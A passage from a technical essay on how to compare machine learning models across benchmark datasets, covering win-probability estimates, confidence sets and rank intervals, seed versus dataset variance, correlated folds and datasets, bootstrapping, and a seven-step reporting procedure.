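| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, 51 classifiers | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.32 | 0.07 |
| Shmuel and colleagues, 20 models | 2.45 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.42 | 0.01 |

The new estimate does best on all three benchmarks, but not by much. On TabZilla, it typically gave the eventual winner a probability of 16.9%, compared with 15.6% for the share of wins. On the other two benchmarks, the probability rose from 3.5% to 3.6% and from 8.6% to 8.9%. The share of wins itself predicted the winner better than the Borda count or a Bradley–Terry model, which supports the earlier point that the average rank is not a good guide to which method will win.

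The method is most useful for separating models with similar numbers of wins. On TabZilla, CatBoost and XGBoost each won 26.7% of the datasets, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. Painsky's estimates are 27.8% for XGBoost and 24.5% for CatBoost.

Painsky also derives fixed weights that limit the worst-case error for benchmarks with few datasets. With $N$ datasets, if only the first two places count, the weight on first place is $1 - 1/(2N+2)$. In the ten-dataset example this weight is about 0.955, which lowers A's estimated chance of winning from 80% to 77%.

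All these estimates depend on which methods are compared. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) notes that adding methods generally lowers each one's chance of beating all the others, and that several of the top methods will often have similar chances. Painsky therefore advises leaving out algorithms that are not serious contenders. The study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had tested many near-identical versions of the same classifiers, and Painsky kept only one version of each.

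### A set of candidates for the best model

An estimate of 36% against 33% is not much of a reason to choose one model over another. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, therefore looks for a set of models that contains the likeliest winner with 95% confidence. The set includes the model with the largest share of wins, $\hat{p}_{\max}$, and every other model whose share is close enough to it. For a large number of datasets, a model stays in the set if

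$$\hat{p}_j \ge \hat{p}_{\max} - 2 \times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{\max}(1-\hat{p}_{\max})}{N}}$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is now just the share of wins. If one repeatedly drew new benchmarks from the same population and built the set each time, at least 95% of the sets would contain the model with the highest true chance of winning. There is no guarantee that the other models in the set are good, or that the likeliest winner wins often.

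The formula needs a large number of datasets. In the ten-dataset example, the margin is 0.50, so B would need a share of at least 0.30 to stay in the set. B has 0.20, so the set would contain only A. That result is too confident, because eight wins out of ten are not significant by an exact test. Painsky also gives a more complicated version that holds for any number of datasets, and uses it for the real benchmarks.

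Among 36 classifiers from the study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, random forest won 25.6% of the datasets, AdaBoost 13.7% and k-nearest neighbours 7.7%. The set contains only random forest and AdaBoost, whereas under the Nemenyi test 28 of the 36 classifiers were not significantly worse than the best one. On the benchmark by Shmuel and colleagues, the set contains only AutoGluon, which combines many models automatically and won 35.1% of the datasets. The Nemenyi test showed no significant difference between AutoGluon and eight others. On TabZilla, where three models each had between 23% and 27% of the wins, the set contains every algorithm, so the results don't rule out any of them.

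Painsky presents the smaller sets as evidence that the method is more powerful than the Nemenyi test. This is only partly fair, because the two methods measure different things. A classifier that nearly always ranks second or third could be indistinguishable from the leader by average rank and still have almost no chance of being the most frequent winner. Leaving it out of Painsky's set and not calling it significantly worse would both be correct.

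### Confidence intervals for ranks

Readers of a leaderboard may care about places other than first. A confidence interval for a rank gives the range of places a model could really hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build such intervals for language models by counting each model's significantly better and worse rivals, as Foucart and colleagues do, with Holm's correction. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly uses confidence intervals for the difference between two models, and treats their order as settled when the interval excludes zero.

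These intervals can have marginal or simultaneous coverage. Marginal coverage means that the interval for any one model, chosen in advance, has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank. Simultaneous coverage means that there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true ranks. Someone who picks out the top model after seeing the leaderboard needs simultaneous coverage, because that model is more likely than others to have been lucky. Simultaneous intervals are wider because they correct for more tests. With 15 models, they correct for all 210 one-sided tests, while marginal intervals correct only for the 14 comparisons that involve one model, in each direction.

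The intervals also depend on which results are treated as separate measurements. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 language models on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as independent, every model's interval contained a single rank. When they averaged the results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

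The narrow intervals are valid only for these questions and prompts. The wider ones apply to new subjects of the same kind, which is closer to what most readers want to know. Using the 100 prompts as the sample also gave narrow intervals, even with only 57 prompts, so the models' order depended much more on the subject than on the prompt's wording.

Neuhof and Benjamini also repeated the analysis with a margin of two percentage points, counting a model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than that. The intervals then overlapped even under the assumption that every answer was independent. The margin plays the same role as a region of practical equivalence, but the analysis is not Bayesian.

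Ordinary rank intervals are also limited on a live leaderboard, because their guarantee covers only a single look at the results, after the evaluation is complete. If people check repeatedly while results are still coming in, an interval is more likely to be wrong at some point. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proposes intervals for the ranks of all models, and these remain valid however often people check.

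### Will the next dataset be like the last ones?

All of these methods predict results on new datasets by assuming that the datasets are independent draws from one population, an assumption that the next section discusses. Painsky's predictions for held-out datasets don't test it, because the held-out datasets came from the same benchmarks. The gains on TabZilla are evidence about other datasets that TabZilla might have included, but only weak evidence about, say, a hospital's own records.

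Predicting how methods will rank outside benchmarks has proved hard. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a study by Piérard and colleagues that tried to predict how computer vision methods would rank in new domains, and found this "far from being an easy or solved problem".

A p-value needs the same assumption when used to draw conclusions about new datasets. But "a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better" sounds more like a forecast than "p = 0.15", so readers may be more likely to forget the assumption.

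### The likeliest winner and the best default

Even a perfect estimate of each model's chance of winning may not identify the model to use. In Painsky's worst case for the weighted estimate, one model always comes second and the others are equally likely to win. In a pool of ten, those nine would each win 11% of the time and have an average rank of 5.9. The tenth would never win, but its average rank would be 2. It would be a very good default, but with enough datasets Painsky's confidence set would leave it out.

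Painsky considers such a case highly unlikely in practice. But in a large pool, the most likely winner can still lose most of the time. Among the 51 classifiers in the table above, Rotation Forest is the most likely to win on a new dataset, but its estimated chance is only 10%. For someone who will use it without trying anything else, how far behind it is on the other 90% of datasets matters much more than its chance of winning.

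The same problem can arise with only two models. In the ten-dataset example, A is more likely to win, but B has the lower expected error. If the errors are on a common scale, someone choosing a default should look first at the estimated difference in expected error and its interval. The chance of winning is more useful to someone who can test several models and wants to know which to try first.

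## Uncertainty across datasets and seeds, and how to report it

Suppose model A's average error is 0.01 below model B's. The gap may change if someone retrains both models on the same datasets with new seeds. It may also change on other datasets, even if training has no randomness. Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty from seeds but does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of datasets, which usually matters more to people who want to use a model on their own data. Papers often include error bars without making clear which of the two uncertainties they cover.

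### The standard error of an average difference

Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation, across datasets, of the true difference between two models' errors. A single training run measures that difference with some noise, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the noise from seed to seed. With $N$ datasets and $S$ seeds on each, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_S^2/S}{N}}$$

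The standard error is how far the measured average would typically fall from the true one if researchers repeated the whole study with new datasets and seeds. If they changed only the seeds, the $\sigma_D$ term would drop out, leaving $\sigma_S/\sqrt{NS}$.

With $\sigma_D = 0.05$ and $\sigma_S = 0.02$, the formulas give:

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Training runs per model | Standard error, same datasets | Standard error, new datasets |
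|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0120 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.0014 | 0.0113 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.0032 | 0.0085 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0014 | 0.0038 |

Going from one seed to ten takes ten times as much computing and lowers the standard error for new datasets by only 6%. Even unlimited seeds would leave it at 0.0112. Doubling the number of datasets lowers it by 29%.

A common mistake is to count 20 datasets with ten seeds each as 200 independent datasets. This gives the standard error of 0.0038 in the last row, about a third of the correct 0.0113. A lead of 0.01 would then look like 2.6 standard errors instead of 0.9.

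We can estimate the standard error without knowing $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$. We average the differences over seeds within each dataset, take the standard deviation of the $N$ averages, and divide by $\sqrt{N}$. That standard deviation already includes the seed noise that remains after averaging. One seed per dataset is therefore enough for a valid standard error, but we need at least two to estimate how much of the variation comes from the seeds.

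Seed noise distorts average ranks more than average errors. In the ten-dataset example, A wins eight datasets by 0.01. If those are the true differences and $\sigma_S$ is 0.02, B has a 31% chance of coming out ahead on each of the eight in a single run, and A's expected average rank is about 1.45 instead of 1.2. With ten seeds, the chance falls to 6% and the expected average rank to 1.25. The expected average error is the same with one seed or ten. Noise therefore brings two models' average ranks closer together, and when leads are small, several seeds are needed for the ranks to be informative.

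In their spectroscopy benchmark, RamanBench, Koddenbrock and colleagues count all models as tied where none does noticeably better than a trivial guess, so noise cannot decide the ranks there.

The formula also assumes that noise is independent across datasets. This fails for pretrained models, which developers train once and then apply to every dataset, so an unlucky pretraining run may hurt the model on all of them. If the average difference varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error for 20 datasets and ten seeds rises from 0.0113 to about 0.0151, and adding datasets cannot bring it below 0.01. Pretraining is expensive, so benchmark authors can seldom measure this variation. It seems fairer to attribute their results to the one released model than to the method behind it.

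### Why folds are not independent

TabArena has 816 train-test splits for its 51 datasets, an average of 16 per dataset. The splits come from repeated cross-validation, so those of one dataset reuse the same examples. With three folds, any two training sets from the same round share half their examples. Repeating the procedure reshuffles the data without adding any.

In *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), Nadeau and Bengio showed that the usual standard error is too small for results like these, and proposed a correction. For $J$ splits whose results have a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the usual formula is $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1/J}$. Theirs is

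$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training examples. With three folds and ten repeats, the correction adds 1/2 to 1/30, which makes the standard error four times as large. Going from three splits to 30 cuts the usual standard error by 68% but the corrected one by only 20%. The correction rests on a rough guess about how strongly the splits correlate, so it is an approximation. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists for a single round of cross-validation.

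Dependence between folds matters most when researchers test models on a single dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues call a model irreplaceable if it is significantly better than all others on a dataset, based on one-sided Wilcoxon tests on the fold-by-fold differences. They count nine of TabArena's 27 models as irreplaceable on at least one dataset. But if the differences are as correlated as the correction assumes, a simple test on 30 folds with a nominal error rate of 5% would find a false difference about a third of the time. The count of nine is therefore probably too high, and the number of models that match the best on each dataset is probably too low.

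A comparison across datasets avoids the problem by first averaging over the folds within each dataset. Demšar treats each dataset as one observation for this reason. The relevant variation is then between datasets, which come from separate sources, and repeated runs only make each dataset's score more reliable.

### Is a benchmark a sample?

Demšar's approach lets researchers generalise to new datasets only if their existing datasets resemble a random sample, which is doubtful for a curated benchmark. On a stricter view, an interval over datasets describes only how much the result depends on which datasets the benchmark contains. Koddenbrock and colleagues take this view of their own intervals, which they say reflect the specific collection "rather than guaranteeing formal frequentist coverage".

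The right interval depends on the claim. An interval that accounts only for seeds and splits is enough to claim that A has the lower average error on these 51 datasets, but claiming that A is the better model for tabular data requires at least an interval that accounts for variation across datasets. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for kinds of data that the benchmark omits.

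The interval is still useful, because if A's lead disappears when a few of the benchmark's datasets are left out, there is little reason to expect it on data from outside the benchmark. A lead that survives may or may not carry over.

### Measurements of the variation

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one random choice at a time on five deep-learning tasks. Redrawing the training and test data changed the results more than changing the starting weights did. They recommended varying as many random choices as possible at once, because changing only the starting weights misses the larger source of variation.

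In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. Training these programs takes so much computation that researchers often ran them only a few times per game and compared the averages. Agarwal and colleagues recommended a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Every resample contains every game, so the resulting confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from rerunning the programs on the same games, but not from testing them on new ones.

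We can roughly estimate the other component, the variation between datasets, from recent papers. Berta and colleagues compare methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities on 104 two-class datasets. The best method, quadratic scaling, lowers the Brier score by an average of 0.0036, with an interval of ±0.0039, which includes zero. This implies a standard deviation between datasets of about 0.020, more than five times the average improvement.

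*Thinking in Depth* gives a similar example, comparing two ways of disabling a component that adjusts a neural network's internal updates. One changes the direction of each update, and the other changes only its size. Over 38 classification datasets, changing the direction lowered accuracy by an average of 0.618 percentage points more than changing the size, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 1.217. This implies a standard deviation across datasets of about 1.6 points. The median difference was only 0.126 points. Changing the direction did more harm on 23 datasets and less on seven, and the two tied on eight. On the 13 regression datasets, changing the direction did more harm every time.

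In another experiment in the same paper, the interval for the mean difference excludes zero, although the median difference is zero. The researchers swapped the component's settings between data rows, either among similar rows or at random, and averaged over three seeds within each dataset. Swapping among similar rows was better than swapping at random by 0.441 points on average, with an interval from 0.057 to 1.031, but it was better on 18 datasets, worse on 14 and tied on six. Someone who saw only the mean and its interval would expect a more consistent benefit.

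These estimates suggest that the dataset term usually deserves more attention than the seed term, though few papers publish enough detail to compare the two directly. Neuhof and Benjamini's comparison of subjects and prompt wordings, covered in the last section, supports the same conclusion.

### Bootstrapping over datasets

A bootstrap over datasets takes little computation because it reuses existing results. The first step is to average each model's errors over folds and seeds, which gives one error per model and dataset. Each draw should keep all the models' results on a dataset together, so that the gaps between models are computed on the same datasets. Several thousand draws give a stable 95% interval for each gap.

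Many papers use only 200 repetitions, which leaves just five values beyond each end of the interval. *Thinking in Depth* uses 20,000 for the experiments on its network's components but 200 for its TabArena ratings.

With few datasets, the bootstrap interval for a mean is too narrow. With ten datasets, it is typically about 18% narrower than a t interval, the standard interval for the mean of a small sample. With three datasets, there are only ten distinct resamples, so it is better to report the three results than an interval.

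Elo ratings are also harder to bootstrap, because a model that loses every contest in a resample has no finite rating. In *Thinking in Depth*, the default linear model has a rating of 121 on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, and its interval extends 2,245 points below that. Many other models have intervals that extend much further up than down, such as 253 points up and 52 down for TabPFN-2.6. This is probably because the calculation keeps the average rating fixed, so the other models' ratings rise when the linear models' ratings fall sharply. Bootstrapping the average rank directly avoids the problem, because an average rank cannot be worse than last place.

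### What published intervals cover

In *Random Voronoi Networks*, Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026) propose encoding tabular data by comparing each row's distances to pairs of training examples. They test the method on a single split of each TabArena dataset and refit the Elo ratings on 200 resamples of the datasets. Each result includes the full noise of its split, so the bootstrap interval covers both that noise and the differences between datasets, although it can't separate them. This is a sensible design for a small computing budget.

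Other papers resample different things, sometimes within a single figure:

| Paper and benchmark | What the interval comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, TabArena | Resampling datasets | Which part comes from seeds or splits |
| *Thinking in Depth*, TabArena | Resampling datasets | New pretraining runs |
| *Thinking in Depth*, TALENT | Shuffling the order of the datasets | The choice of datasets, and seeds |
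| Berta and colleagues, larger benchmarks | Resampling datasets | Kinds of data not included |
| Berta and colleagues, smaller benchmarks | Resampling single experiments | Links between experiments on one dataset |
| Koddenbrock and colleagues, RamanBench | Resampling prediction targets | Links between targets from one dataset |

The TALENT intervals are the easiest to misread. *Thinking in Depth* computes Elo ratings on this benchmark of tabular data under 30 random orders of the datasets, and the intervals show only how much the ratings vary with the order, which has no bearing on how good the models are. The interval for RETRO, the paper's new model, is 724 points wide on TALENT's 300 datasets and 157 on TabArena's 51. A reader who took both intervals as measures of uncertainty about datasets would conclude that the larger benchmark is far less informative.

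The appendix to *Thinking in Depth* explains the difference. RETRO is also second on TALENT by Elo but third by average rank, with 5.41 against 5.22 for EXAONE-Tabular. Koddenbrock and colleagues use the same kind of rating, but they average each rating over 200 orders and calculate the interval separately by resampling.

When a benchmark has few datasets, Berta and colleagues treat each experiment, rather than each dataset, as one observation. One of their multiclass benchmarks has 84 experiments from eight datasets, each with up to 11 classifiers. On this benchmark, ensemble temperature scaling improves the log-loss by 0.0011 ± 0.0008, which looks significant. If results within each dataset are so similar that the benchmark effectively has only eight observations, the interval could be as wide as ±0.0026, and the improvement could be zero. Their ImageNet benchmark has eight classifiers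 on one dataset, so its intervals apply to other classifiers on ImageNet but not to other images.

This choice makes the intervals narrowest, relative to the real uncertainty, where there are the fewest datasets. Berta and colleagues state in their captions and tables which unit they used, so readers can adjust for it.

### Datasets that come from one experiment

Even separately listed datasets may not be independent. RamanBench includes the same chemical mixtures measured on eight instruments, and many of its datasets contain several quantities to predict, as many as 12. Koddenbrock and colleagues rank the models separately on each of the 169 quantities, which come from only 77 datasets.

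If $m$ related datasets have a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, they carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eight related datasets are worth about 1.8.

The effect is largest in RamanBench's critical difference diagrams, which count every combination of target and seed as a separate result. The 56 regression datasets have 148 targets, so three seeds give 444 results. This makes the critical difference about 2.8 times smaller than it would be with one result per dataset, so models that look significantly different in these diagrams may not be.

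Resampling whole groups of related datasets corrects the interval but not the average, in which a dataset with 12 targets still has 12 times the influence of a dataset with one. Averaging within each dataset first, and then across datasets, corrects both the interval and the average.

Koddenbrock and colleagues checked whether related datasets affected their ranking by recalculating it with three different units: datasets, groups of related experiments, and the four fields of application. The leading group of models stayed the same each time. This is good evidence that the group's lead is not due to near-duplicates, but it doesn't settle the order within the group.

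### Why overlapping intervals are not enough

Readers often check whether two models differ by looking at whether their error bars overlap. This can hide a very consistent difference, because the error bar for a single model includes the variation in difficulty between datasets, which affects both models alike. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two standard errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors, the standard error of the difference is

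$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

Suppose a new version of model B has lower error than the original on all ten datasets, by 0.005 on half of them and by 0.015 on the other half. The original's average error is 0.128, with a t interval from 0.101 to 0.155. The new version's is 0.118, with an interval from about 0.091 to 0.145. The two intervals mostly overlap, but the average difference is 0.010, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.014, so the improvement is clear.

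Requiring that two intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the estimates are uncorrelated. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 0.05 level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. On the 104 two-class datasets in Berta and colleagues, quadratic scaling comes first of 20 with an improvement of 0.0036 ± 0.0039, and a histogram method comes last with −0.0044 ± 0.0049. These intervals overlap slightly, but if the two estimates were independent, their difference would be 0.0080 ± 0.0063, which excludes zero.

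Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so an interval for a single model's rating isn't well defined. Koddenbrock and colleagues set the random forest's rating at 1,000 but still give it an interval, because they held the average rating of all models fixed while resampling. If they had instead fixed the random forest's rating in every resample, its interval would shrink to a point and the other models' intervals would mostly widen. The interval for the difference between two models' ratings would be the same either way.

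### A reporting procedure

Seven steps cover most of what a reader needs to judge a comparison across datasets:

1. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Before running the models, choose the main summary, the pool, the treatment of ties and missing results, and the unit for resampling. Authors who choose afterwards can move many models close to the top, as Nießl and colleagues found.
2. **Publish the full table.** Give one error for each model, dataset, split and seed, so that others can calculate a different summary. Size is rarely an obstacle. Berta and colleagues republished the predictions behind nearly 2,000 experiments in 1.71 gigabytes, whereas the original sources take up hundreds.
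3. **Report average rank together with a measure of magnitude.** This can be the average error if the errors share a scale, or the geometric mean of error ratios if they don't.
4. **Give paired differences with intervals over datasets.** Add the median difference and the numbers of wins, ties and losses, since a few datasets can dominate the mean. Resample related datasets as a group.
5. **Report seed variation separately.** Say what each seed changes. In RamanBench it changes both the train-test split and the model's starting weights, while in other studies it may change only the weights.
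6. **State how often each model comes top when the datasets are resampled.** This is a measure of stability, and it is not the probability that the model is best.
7. **Name the models that the data do not separate from the leader.** Use a correction that covers all pairs.

The percentages in step 6 tend to look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose two models are equally good and one leads by luck. Resampling adds about as much noise as produced the lead. Half the time this new noise favours the leader, and half of the rest of the time it is too small to reverse the lead. The leader therefore stays ahead in about 75% of resamples on average, so 80% is weak evidence that it is better.

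For the ten-dataset example, we can calculate the bootstrap probabilities without simulation. Each resample consists of ten draws, and each draw has a probability of 0.2 of picking one of the two datasets on which A loses, so the number of such picks follows a binomial distribution. A has the better average rank if there are at most four, which happens in 97% of resamples. B has the lower average error if there is at least one, which happens in 89%.

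The example needs one more assumption, about seeds. Suppose each error is an average over five seeds, and the difference between A and B on a dataset has a standard deviation of 0.005 from seed to seed. The authors could then write:

On ten datasets with five seeds each, model A has the better average rank (1.2 against 1.8) and model B has the lower average error (0.128 against 0.160). A wins eight datasets by 0.01 each and loses two by 0.20 each, so the median difference in error is 0.01 in A's favour. A's average error is 0.032 higher than B's (95% bootstrap interval over datasets −0.010 to 0.095), and its average rank is 0.6 places better (0 to 1.0). The difference in error between the models has a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds, so new seeds are unlikely to change the winner on any dataset. A has the better average rank in 97% of resamples of the datasets, and B has the lower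 average error in 89%. With only ten datasets, neither lead is statistically clear. A is more likely to win on a similar dataset, but B avoids the large errors on the two datasets where A loses.
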